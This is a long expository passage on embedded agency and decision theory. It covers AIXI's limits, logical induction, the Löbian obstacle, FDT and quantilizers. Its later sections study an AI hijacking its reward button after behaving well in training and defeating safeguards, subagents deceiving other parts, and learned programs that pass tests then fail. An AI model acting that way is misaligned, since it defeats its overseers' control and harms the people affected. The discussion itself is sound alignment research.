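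One suggestion was to use proof length to distinguish real consequences from spurious ones. Garrabrant made an informal conjecture along these lines, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against it with an example in which an agent receives 10 for one action if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and 5 for any other action. Under the conjecture, something that intuitively isn't a consequence of the first action counts as one.

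Of the four parts of the expected-utility premise, these cases most damage the result part, the assumption that every available action has a defined result. An agent that prefers $10 to $5 has a sound utility function, and its arg max works correctly on the scores it receives. But it has no trustworthy score for the bill it doesn't take, and Fallenstein's comparison shows that this hurts the agent precisely because it is trying to maximize. The cases also damage the belief part. Updating on the low card and then choosing afresh leads Alice to a policy that loses twice as much money on average. The known remedy requires a prior that already contains every situation she might meet, which is more than an agent smaller than its world can hold.

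## Forming beliefs about a world larger than the agent

UDT needs a prior that covers every situation the agent might meet, and Emmy is too small to hold one. She therefore can't rely on realizability, the assumption that the prior gives the true environment nonzero probability. Solomonoff's convergence result depends on this assumption, and only part of Bayesian theory holds without it.

### What Bayes' rule still guarantees

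Think of each hypothesis as an expert forecaster and of its probability as Emmy's trust in that expert. A forecaster's loss, in bits, is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a forecast of 1/2 costs one bit and a forecast of 1/4 costs two. Emmy's own forecast is the average of the experts' forecasts, weighted by trust. If her initial trust in expert h is π(h), the probability P(e) that she gives to a whole history e is at least π(h) × h(e). Taking logarithms gives

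$$-\log_2 P(e)\;\le\;-\log_2 h(e)+\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

If a Bayesian forecaster gives an expert a prior probability of 1/8, her total log loss will never exceed that expert's by more than three bits, however long she goes on. A bound of this kind holds for every expert at once, even if all of them are wrong. Under the Solomonoff prior, the gap for a program of ℓ bits is at most about ℓ bits. Demski and Garrabrant therefore warn against describing AIXI as assuming that the world is computable. AIXI predicts almost as well as each computable predictor in any world, so the computability assumption applies to the predictors it is compared with.

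Doing almost as well as the experts doesn't help much if the experts are bad. Suppose a machine prints ten ones, then keeps alternating between twenty zeros and twenty ones. Emmy has only two hypotheses, which she considers equally likely at first: each digit is a one with probability 3/4, or each digit is a one with probability 1/4. Every one triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and every zero divides them by three. After the first ten ones, the odds are 59,049 to 1 for the first hypothesis. After the next twenty zeros, they are 59,049 to 1 for the second, and they swing back and forth forever.

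After 1,000 digits, Emmy and her two hypotheses have each lost about 1,208 bits, so the bound holds. Someone who treated the machine as a fair coin would have lost 1,000 bits, and someone who had noticed the runs would have lost very few.

Most of the failures that Demski and Garrabrant list for the unrealizable case occur in this example:

- Emmy's beliefs never converge.
- They are not calibrated. When she gives a one a probability of nearly 75%, a one follows only about half the time.
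- Her estimate of the average is poor. Half of the digits are ones, but she is usually almost sure that the share is 3/4 or 1/4.
- She is wrong about a hidden variable, the machine's bias, and becomes almost certain of values that it doesn't have.

Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent may also misidentify what causes what. (Infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which beliefs are sets of distributions, is one attempt to recover guarantees in such cases.)

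### From predictions to actions

The loss bound covers only what Emmy observes. To act well, she also needs to know what other actions would have led to, and she collects no data on those. According to Demski and Garrabrant, nobody knows whether AIXI acts well without realizability. They mention two positive results that both assume realizability. The first is that AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn at random from the Solomonoff prior, but this is hardly more than the definition of AIXI. The second concerns a modified AIXI that uses Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random in proportion to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true. In the long run, this agent approaches the best possible behaviour in any environment that a Turing machine with access to random bits can generate.

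Even realizability doesn't ensure that AIXI acts well. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied how AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which, like the choice of a programming language, determines which programs are short. This choice hardly matters for prediction, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore changes the bound on errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that there is no similar guarantee for AIXI's actions.

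Their main construction starts from any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. Let ξ be AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments, with rewards between 0 and 1. Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and that gives a reward of zero forever once the agent departs from π. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. They then mix the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

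The mixture ξ′ is still a valid prior for AIXI, because it gives every computable environment some weight and some universal machine produces it. ν and ξ make identical predictions as long as the agent follows π, so experience never changes their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, AIXI stays 99% sure that any departure from π leads to hell. Even if departing would otherwise earn the highest possible reward, its expected value would be less than 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps following π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01.

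In one example, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets a third of the bits right. AIXI with this "dogmatic" prior follows π, although guessing at random would get half right. The agent that refused the $10 bill was in a similar position. Its false belief about the untaken action came from a proof rather than from the prior, but in both cases the belief keeps the agent from taking the action that would refute it.

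The result undermines claims that AIXI is optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the test uses the same universal machine as AIXI. If the two machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. With some machines, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

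Every policy has the property Hutter had earlier proved for AIXI: no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any policy and any challenger, there is a computable environment that, once their actions first differ, rewards the policy forever and gives the challenger nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine.

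Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but this is not enough to dismiss their result, because no one has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One proposal is to accept a machine only if short programs translate between it and a reference machine in both directions. The choice of reference machine is then arbitrary. The test can also accept the dogmatic machine, because with ε = 0.01 that machine needs only seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the translation in the other direction is also short if π is simple.

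Extra exploration helps more. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, comes to do as well as possible on average over time, whichever machine it uses. To do this, it must take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where its actions no longer matter, since no agent could do better from there.

The difficulty with priors doesn't depend on embeddedness, since the agents in these theorems stand outside their environments and have unlimited computing power. Emmy, the embedded agent, has the same difficulty, along with those that come from being part of her environment.

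### A world that reacts to the model

An agent outside its world can at least assume realizability without contradiction. But Emmy's beliefs are part of her world, and the world can respond to them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road still under construction, while the builders look at the map and route the road somewhere else, so that no map can be accurate. The same contradiction arises if two people both play rock-paper-scissors to win and each can predict the other better than chance.

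Game theorists resolve it by letting players randomize. If each player chooses each move with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But this solution assumes the players already know each other's strategies, whereas an agent like AIXI is supposed to learn them. To do so, each player needs a prior that gives some probability to the other's true behaviour, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. If each player tries to meet this condition by simulating the other, the simulations never end.

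AIXI does not consider any world that contains AIXI because, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, calculating its actions is harder than running any environment in its hypothesis class. Reflective oracles are devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. They remove the contradiction by randomizing, but agents built on them still need unlimited computing power.

### Uncertainty about logic

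A small agent can, in one sense, hold a true hypothesis about a large world. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe could fit on a few pages, so Emmy might know them and still be unable to work out what follows from them. Bayesians mean more than this by having a hypothesis. Standard theory requires logical omniscience, so an agent that believes the laws also knows all their consequences.

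Without omniscience, even ordinary learning from evidence becomes unclear. Bayes' rule rewards a hypothesis according to the probability it gave to what happened. If Emmy has a theory of the weather but can't calculate what it predicts for today, she doesn't know how much credit the theory deserves when it rains. (She could rely on rougher models that talk about clouds instead of molecules, but the models may contradict each other, and something she values may have no place in the more accurate one, which researchers call an ontological crisis.)

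One remedy is to assign probabilities to mathematical statements as well, but no computable assignment can be consistent with a theory rich enough to include arithmetic. This follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that such a theory leaves some statements undecided and that no computable procedure can consistently settle them all.

No computable assignment of probabilities can give every theorem probability one and also obey the laws of probability. If such an assignment existed, one could go through all statements in order and accept either each statement or its negation, choosing one that has positive probability together with everything accepted so far. At least one of the two always does. This procedure would settle every statement without ever contradicting the theory, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

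Emmy must therefore choose between probabilities that she can't compute and probabilities that are inconsistent. If she uses inconsistent ones and corrects them each time she proves something new, her prior still contains no hypothesis that agrees with all of mathematics, so realizability fails for logic too. Demski and Garrabrant report that in this setting an agent's beliefs swing wildly as it learns more true theorems, and don't approach reasonable estimates.

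The usual defence of the laws of probability also needs revision. An agent whose betting odds break these laws is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it would accept but that guarantees a loss. An agent that obeys the laws is safe if it knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Suppose Emmy gives even odds that a 300-digit number is prime. A bookmaker who has already checked the number on a faster computer can take her money without risk. Calling Emmy irrational for this would be harsh, because any agent with limited computing power can lose such a bet.

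*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and four co-authors, weakened the requirement. It describes a stock market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for that statement. The traders are programs that must choose their trades within a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits the market.

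*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains intuitively why this leads to good reasoning. If a fast program can find a pattern in logic that the prices don't reflect, a trader can use the pattern to make money. Suppose that every day the market sells shares in a new statement that some far-off digit of π is a 7. Each share costs 30 cents and pays $1 if the statement is true. If about a tenth of these statements turn out to be true, a trader who sells one share a day earns 20 cents per share on average. The prices therefore have to fall towards 10 cents, long before anyone calculates the digits.

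*Logical Induction* also proves that a computable logical inductor exists. The construction merges a list of traders into a single "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day. It then sets prices at which the supertrader does not trade, which is possible for any single trader. These prices protect the market from every trader on the list.

Logical induction shows that a computable reasoner can meet a demanding standard without being omniscient. However, the standard concerns only long-run behavior. A reasoner can meet it despite setting any finite number of bad prices, and on a given day its prices for related statements may violate the rules of probability. Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction as an early attempt to do for mathematical uncertainty what Solomonoff did for prediction.

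### The anvil problem

Emmy, who already struggles to describe the outside world and to draw conclusions from what she knows, also has to find herself in her description of the world. AIXI's hypotheses leave out the computation that chooses its actions, so it has no hypothesis in which a falling anvil destroys that computation. An AIXI with a robot body might therefore drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen, and it could not learn from the mistake.

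In the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, Fox grants that from one perspective the missing self-model is a mere detail that a formal abstraction has to leave out. But Fox considers understanding self-analysis and self-modification essential for people who want to build a general AI.

One reply is that AIXI can represent its own death. The probabilities in its prior add up to less than one, since some programs stop producing output. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that no further observation will arrive, which they call death. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a state with zero reward forever, although its design includes no such state.

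Whether the agent avoids death then depends on the range of its rewards. Suppose it knows its environment and can expect a reward of 0.6 in every cycle while it lives. Since death is worth zero, it stays alive. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −0.4 per cycle and death is still worth zero, so it takes the first certain way to die. The same subtraction would not change the behavior of a reward maximizer that never dies. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an AI shuts itself down once it becomes intelligent enough to be dangerous.

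Their other main result is that AIXI becomes ever more confident that it is safe as long as it survives, whatever the true risk. Suppose it compares a world in which it has a 10% chance of dying in each cycle with an otherwise identical world in which it never dies. Each cycle it survives multiplies the odds for the dangerous world by 0.9, so after 50 cycles they have fallen to about half a percent of their starting value. AIXI may still expect to die if it does something it has never done, so it need not conclude that it is immortal.

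This reply gives AIXI a way to represent the end of its experience, though the interpretation is optional. Leike and Hutter mention the same reading of the missing probability, but say that their own work does not depend on it and that the device is mainly a technical trick. The reply also leaves open whether AIXI would connect the end of its experience with anvils. And it covers only death, while an anvil might leave the hardware running but choosing badly, whereas AIXI's formula assumes that every later choice will be the best one available.

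Cole Wyeth addresses this kind of damage in a forum post on AIXI's "off-policy" behaviour, meaning what it does after a history that includes actions it would not have chosen. Suppose engineers interfere with AIXI's hardware and make it go left when it would have gone right. The formula does not specify how AIXI should treat that step afterwards. The simplest rule is to record "left" as the action and continue as well as possible. Wyeth compares AIXI under this rule to a player who takes over the controller from a careless friend. The player learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves, and AIXI likewise learns nothing about its hardware.

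Under Wyeth's alternative rule, the agent ignores the record of its actions. For each past cycle, it recalculates what it would have chosen given its observations and treats that as the action it took. Its history then contains "right" while its camera shows that it went left, so it has to explain the mismatch as an effect of the environment.

Wyeth proves that if the interference follows a computable rule, this agent's observations have the same probabilities as an undamaged AIXI's would in a world whose rules include the interference. AIXI's hypotheses include such worlds. After harmless tampering by its engineers, the agent should learn that physical contact with its hardware can corrupt its actions, and infer that an anvil might corrupt them permanently.

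Hutter has long argued that AIXI would not drop the anvil, because people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly avoided doing so. Wyeth's result partly supports him, but it requires a supervised period before the agent can do serious damage, and it assumes the agent calculates its choices perfectly. Wyeth could not prove how an approximation would behave. The agent also never believes that its choices depend on its hardware, only that something may change them before they take effect. This may be enough to stop it from dropping the anvil, but it is less clear that it would help the agent decide whether to upgrade its hardware. Wyeth agreed with a commenter that an agent may find an increase in its intelligence harder to understand than a decrease.

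### Trusting a smarter successor

A smarter successor may be an improved version of Emmy or another agent that she builds. She can't predict all of its choices to make sure it keeps her goals, because if she could, she wouldn't need it. Demski and Garrabrant compare the trust she needs to that of someone planning a drive through an unfamiliar city, who chooses the route but not every step and relies on a later self to handle the details.

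Bayesian theory cannot represent this kind of trust, because for a logically omniscient agent, knowing that its successor will act rationally is the same as knowing which policy the successor will follow. UDT makes the problem worse because the earlier, less capable self has to choose the whole policy. With two actions and ten possible observations, it must choose among 1,024 policies rather than between two actions.

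Agents that reason by proof run into the *Löbian obstacle*. Suppose Emmy takes an action only if she can prove it is safe, and she is considering a successor that uses the same proof system and follows the same rule.

1. To approve the successor, she wants to show that whatever it does will be safe.
2. It will act on anything it can prove safe. So for each action, she needs to prove "if there is a proof that this action is safe, then it is safe".
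3. By Löb's theorem, her system can prove such a conditional only if it can also prove the second half on its own.
4. Her system would therefore have to prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

If she trusted the successor because it reasons as she does, her own reasoning would thus become worthless. She can prove these conditionals about a strictly weaker proof system, but then her successor must use weaker logic than she does, and its successor weaker logic still, which is the wrong direction for an agent that wants to improve. Trusting future selves without any reason also fails, because an agent that does so can put off a task forever (the procrastination paradox).

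In this form, the obstacle affects only agents that require proof, and no one expects real AI systems to work that way. Demski and Garrabrant report some limited models of trust that avoid both dangers, but so far these cover only agents that aim for an acceptable level of utility, not agents that maximize it. Fallenstein found the same division between these two kinds of agent in the five-and-ten problem.

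For an embedded agent like Emmy, building a successor is not very different from continuing to exist, since her future self is also part of the environment. The Dutch book argument for Bayesian updating shows, in effect, that an agent that revises its beliefs in any other way will sometimes act on Monday against what it does on Tuesday. Emmy can't do Bayesian updating, so she risks conflict with her future self.

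### Conflict inside one agent

Emmy can also be in conflict with herself at a single moment. Since she is made of parts, she has to divide hard problems among them. If her aim is to save the world, she may give one part the subgoal of making money. A part that cares only about money might propose a plan that looks purely commercial but destroys the world to make more money. Demski and Garrabrant want subgoals that stay tied to the main goal, so that a part designing stairs cares about stairs only as parts of a house. But if every part had the whole goal, dividing the problem would not make it any smaller.

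"Embedded Agency" also describes a simple agent in which one part tries to form accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, its easiest way to succeed may be to deceive the first. The paper admits that treating the two parts as separate agents isn't very realistic, but the example shows why an agent should not depend on its parts being equally powerful.

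Emmy may also create such parts by accident. When she doesn't know how to solve a problem, she can search through many possible programs for one that works. The program she finds may itself be searching for something, and its aim may differ from hers outside the cases she tested. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of evolution, which selected organisms for reproduction and produced humans, who want many other things.

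Testing can't, in general, rule out a program that behaves well for a long time and then fails. Suppose a program is supposed to print only ones, and a single zero would be a catastrophe. Some L-bit programs print ones for a very long time and then a zero. Let BB(L) be the longest such delay. To be sure of a program by watching it, Emmy would have to wait through BB(L) ones. BB(L) is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. Even if only one L-bit program is deceptive, the average delay is roughly BB(L)/2<sup>L</sup>, which also outgrows every computable function. This is a worst case for someone who treats the program as a black box, and being able to read the program would change the problem.

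### Too costly or the wrong kind

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the feature that makes a model require too much computation sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it should explain. They don't object to an ideal just because nobody could run it. Their argument responds to a possible defense against most of these criticisms, which is that AIXI is an ideal that real agents should approximate as closely as their computing resources allow.

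Only some of the cases above are problems of computing power. A learner with a few thousand hypotheses is a version of AIXI that needs far less computation, and the loss bound holds for it too. In that respect, AIXI's only fault is that it needs too much computation. But AIXI never has to think of a new hypothesis, because it starts with all of them. It never has to judge a belief whose consequences it hasn't worked out, or decide whether to trust an agent that knows more than it does. AIXI has no solution to these problems, so a version that needs less computation can't approximate one. More computing power doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle either, because the obstacle comes from the logic of the agent's trust in itself.

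The problem mainly undermines the belief part of the expected-utility premise. Emmy could still average utilities using whatever probabilities she has and choose the action with the highest average. But Savage's theorem, which is supposed to justify the averaging, yields probabilities that obey all the laws of probability. No agent that can compute its own odds has such probabilities if the bets include bets on arithmetic.

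## The view that expected utility remains the standard

Someone can accept every failure described so far and still hold that an ideal agent maximizes expected utility. On this view, Emmy, like AIXI, should pick the action with the best average result, and the open problem is defining "result" and "average" for an agent inside its world. The critique then counts against Hutter's account of how an agent meets the standard, but not against the standard itself. "Embedded Agency" and MIRI's earlier work both give this reading considerable support.

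### What the critique leaves alone

People who reject expected utility usually reject one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Demski and Garrabrant never discuss those axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), and their long bibliography lists neither von Neumann and Morgenstern nor Savage. Their complaints about arg max and Bayesian updating concern the inputs to the calculation, namely the result of each action and the set of hypotheses. They write that "optimization is clearly an important part of agency", and regret that nobody can yet define it for Emmy, their embedded agent.

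Demski and Garrabrant describe UDT, the rule of choosing a policy in advance, as "maximizing expected utility of reactions to observations, from a state of ignorance". Under UDT, the agent chooses between policies instead of actions and calculates expected utility from a different point of view. They then object that a small agent can't search so many policies, but they don't object to it wanting the best one.

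*Embedded Agency* treats Goodhart's law the same way. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes for the measure. In one of the paper's examples, the true values of the options follow a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1, and every measurement is too high or too low by exactly 10, with equal chance. An option that measures 9.3 is almost certainly worth −0.7, since the alternative, 19.3, is practically impossible. An option that measures −8.5 is almost certainly worth 1.5. A Bayesian who estimates the true values therefore picks the second option, which is better despite its lower measurement.

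Demski and Garrabrant's first answer to this kind of error is "just use Bayes!", though they add that the calculation is often too hard and that the estimate can be trusted only under realizability. They give a similar answer for a more dangerous kind of error, in which strong optimization leads to situations where the measure no longer tracks the goal. A Bayesian solution works there in principle if the prior reflects the risks. In both cases, an agent with the right probabilities gets the right answer by maximizing expected utility.

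This also helps explain why they call AIXI both "a bit of a foil" and an inspiration. Its formula shows what Emmy lacks, but it also sets the level of precision they want in a theory of her beliefs, whose foundations should be "similarly as strong as the foundations Bayesianism provides for dualistic agents". They share Hutter's aim of an exact account of ideal agency but argue that his account doesn't cover her. Still, one can admire AIXI's precision without accepting that a theory of Emmy must have her maximize the same kind of quantity.

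### New counterfactuals, same maximization

MIRI's earlier papers are more explicit. In their research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein start from expected utility twice. To formalize the problem of intelligence, they suggest writing down a utility function and calculating the expected utility of running the agent. To formalize a good decision, they suggest returning the available action with the highest expected utility. They object that each method is "not a full specification". The first doesn't specify which possible worlds to consider, how probable they are or how to score an agent in them. The second doesn't specify which actions are available or what "would happen" if the agent took them. They want to fill these gaps and don't propose a different method.

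Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, also trace the fault to counterfactuals. In a footnote, they assume preferences that fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem "for simplicity", and add that the problems of decision theory arise however one encodes preferences.

One of their cases is a trap for evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about its results. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is coming and can predict the AI perfectly. The researcher sends the AI a letter asking for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The letter explains all this.

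An evidential agent pays when it receives the letter. Given the letter, paying means there is no scandal, so the agent expects to lose $100 million instead of $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. An agent disposed to pay loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, for an average loss of $100.2 million. An agent disposed to refuse loses money only if there is a scandal, for an average loss of $0.6 million.

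A causal agent, which counts only the physical effects of its action, refuses to pay here but gives in to a different threat. The researcher releases a virus that will cost both parties at least $150 million unless the agent wires $100 million. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so the causal agent pays. The researcher releases the virus only against agents that will pay, so an agent that would refuse never faces it. In both cases, Soares and Fallenstein judge a decision theory by how much its followers lose. They use expected utility to criticize particular ways of calculating it.

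Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state this position outright. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is a co-founder of MIRI.) A functional agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results, and assumes that copies and accurate predictions of the procedure change along with that output. Yudkowsky and Soares write that evidential, causal and functional decision theory all "are expected utility theories". All three tell the agent to take the action *a* that maximizes

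$$EU(a)=\sum_j P(a\hookrightarrow o_j\,;x)\;U(o_j)$$

where x is what the agent has observed, the o<sub>j</sub> are the possible outcomes, and P(a ↪ o<sub>j</sub>; x) is the probability of o<sub>j</sub> in the hypothetical case where the agent does *a*.

The theories disagree only about what the hooked arrow means. An evidential agent reads it as conditional probability, and a causal agent reads it as physical causation. A functional agent imagines a change in the output of its decision function and in whatever depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, who derived the expected-utility sum from axioms about preference and belief without fixing the arrow's meaning.

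In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, a functional agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. A causal agent takes both for the extra $1,000.

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent using evidential decision theory refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An agent using functional decision theory smokes because the lesion contains no model of the agent and isn't affected by its decision.

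The third case is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to town only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, and the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Once she is in town, she gains nothing by paying.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Hitchhiker in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Takes one box | Refrains | Doesn't pay |
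| Causal | Takes both boxes | Smokes | Doesn't pay |
| Functional | Takes one box | Smokes | Pays |

If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the driver misjudges honest and dishonest people equally often, a hitchhiker who would pay loses $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for one who wouldn't. Causal decision theorists often reply that such problems merely reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent only has to be predictably willing to take one box, however it reaches that decision. They write that "utility has primacy" and prefer their theory because its followers get more utility.

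A functional agent must imagine its own decision function returning an output it logically can't return. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no one has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They regard the problem as technical rather than philosophical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. Their theory keeps the maximization but doesn't fully specify what would result from each action. Until someone defines the arrow, the formula can't be applied to the cases that separate their theory from its rivals, except by intuition.

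### The reward button

Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who reward AIXI by pressing a button whenever it does something they like, so that AIXI has to work out what they want. But it can get more reward by taking control of the button, which researchers call *wireheading*. AIXI might also behave as intended throughout training and seize the button only after deployment.

The programmers could build the button into the agent as a sealed box that issues rewards. They could even make the box intelligent and have it punish any attempt at tampering. But the agent would still want a high output from the box, so it would have a reason to defeat every safeguard.

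In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a different design, the *observation-utility maximizer*. Before it acts, this agent predicts what each plan would lead to and scores the predictions with its current utility function. Suppose the intact box would give 10 points to a future in which the agent does useful work and 0 to one in which it hijacks the box, while a hijacked box would give 1,000. A reward maximizer compares 10 with 1,000 and hijacks the box, whereas Dewey's agent compares 10 with 0 and does the work. Demski and Garrabrant find it very interesting that a reward maximizer works against one safeguard after another, yet "the problem vanishes" with this change.

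"Embedded Agency" fixes a defect in AIXI by replacing its reward with a utility function, which is good evidence that Demski and Garrabrant had not turned against utility functions. Soares and Fallenstein had described a similar problem in their agenda, warning that agents with high scores on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure would probably seize control of their observation channels. They wanted a measure that scores what happens in the environment, not only what the agent observes.

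Someone still has to supply the utility function. Dewey's agent can learn it over time from a human-specified prior over possible utility functions, but this gives the agent new ways to game its goal. Demski and Garrabrant write, "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked". For example, if the agent learns that value lies in satisfying human preferences, it might give people a drug that makes them want nothing except the drug, because they would then be easy to satisfy.

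It can also be hard to score outcomes against a simple goal. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent whose goal is to produce as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as an arrangement of atoms. The agent's model of the world may be a program that doesn't mention atoms, so someone must specify which parts of the program count as diamond. All these difficulties concern which utility function the agent should have and how to connect it to the world. They make the utility part of the premise hard to implement, but they don't show that an ideal agent lacks a utility function.

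### Quantilizers and the choice of a successor

Demski and Garrabrant also discuss the *quantilizer*, an agent Jessica Taylor designed at MIRI that deliberately doesn't maximize. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for it with an expected-utility maximizer that is tasked with making money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks actions by a score V, which is an imperfect stand-in for what its designers want. It also has a "trusted" probability distribution over actions, and the designers believe that V's average error over this distribution is at most c. The quantilizer picks an action at random from the top fraction f of the distribution, as ranked by V.

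In the worst case, all the error lies in the fraction f of the total probability that the quantilizer keeps, and the average overestimate within that fraction is c/f. If c = 0.1, this bound is 10 when the quantilizer keeps the top 1% (f = 0.01) and 1 when it keeps the top 10%. An expected error of 10 may be tolerable if good plans score 1,000, but the bound is useless if all scores lie between 0 and 1. Designers who can accept an expected error of r can set f = c/r.

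Choosing apples shows why this is safer than maximizing. If one apple in a heap of 1,000 is rotten, a random pick is rotten with probability 1/1,000. A random pick from the ten most attractive apples is rotten with probability at most 1/10. If the most attractive apple is the rotten one, a maximizer picks it every time. Similarly, the bound c/f grows without limit as f approaches zero.

Demski and Garrabrant find quantilization appealing but ask where the trusted distribution comes from and how anyone would estimate c. They also worry that designers can improve apparent performance by accepting more risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Finally, they object that quantilization probably doesn't "tile", meaning that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

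One test of a decision rule is reflective stability, which means that an agent using the rule would keep it when building a successor or rewriting itself. A quantilizer ranks all its plans by V, including plans for successors. A successor that maximizes V will usually achieve a higher V than one that picks at random from the top 1% of plans. So if the trusted distribution includes plans for building maximizers, they will tend to rank high, and the quantilizer may well choose one. By contrast, an agent that maximizes a utility function u has an obvious reason to want a successor that also maximizes u.

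Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same test, because they expect the correct decision theory "to endorse its own use". A maximizer can fail this test. Suppose an agent that uses causal decision theory expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow. It sees that becoming a one-boxer today will cause the predictor to fill the box, so it rewrites itself to stop using that theory in future problems. It still takes both boxes wherever the prediction has already been made. Some causal decision theorists accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way, but Yudkowsky and Soares reserve "rational" for procedures that the best theory of action endorses.

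The test supports maximizers less than it first seems to, because the known results on trusting a successor don't cover them. The case for maximizers therefore rests on the informal argument that they would want their goals pursued.

### Yudkowsky's argument from coherence

Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a reason to keep expected utility as the standard even if no embedded agent can carry out the calculation. The essay, which Demski and Garrabrant cite when they discuss sure-loss bets, argues that agents whose choices don't fit expected utility give up things they themselves want. This argument doesn't start by asking the reader to accept axioms.

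His first example is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. A diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She has a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. She then accepts a free swap to onion, and another to mushroom. She ends up with the slice she started with and one penny less, which could not happen if she ranked the three toppings consistently.

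An agent also needs consistent exchange rates between quantities of goods. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. This couldn't have happened if she had traded at consistent relative values. Yudkowsky identifies those values with utilities.

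He argues for probabilities in a similar way. Suppose someone weights heads by 0.6 and tails by 0.7. She is offered 0.8 apples if a coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. She values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts and gets 0.8 apples for one apple. If her weights added up to less than one, she would refuse trades that are certain to benefit her.

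In a slightly adapted version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. With u($0) set to 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), which is the same as 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), so no utility function satisfies both.

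Yudkowsky turns these preferences into a loss with a switch and a coin. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets $1 million when the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million when it is at B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, her options are a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she can have $1 million for certain, so she pays another penny to move it back. She has paid two cents to leave the switch where it was. If the coin lands heads, she has wasted one. (The trick requires her to choose afresh after the toss, and critics of the independence axiom dispute this step.)

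Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on the website for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, makes the general claim that if no consistent preference ordering fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy is certain to do better. Critics, in *There are no coherence theorems* and elsewhere, deny that any theorem establishes this.

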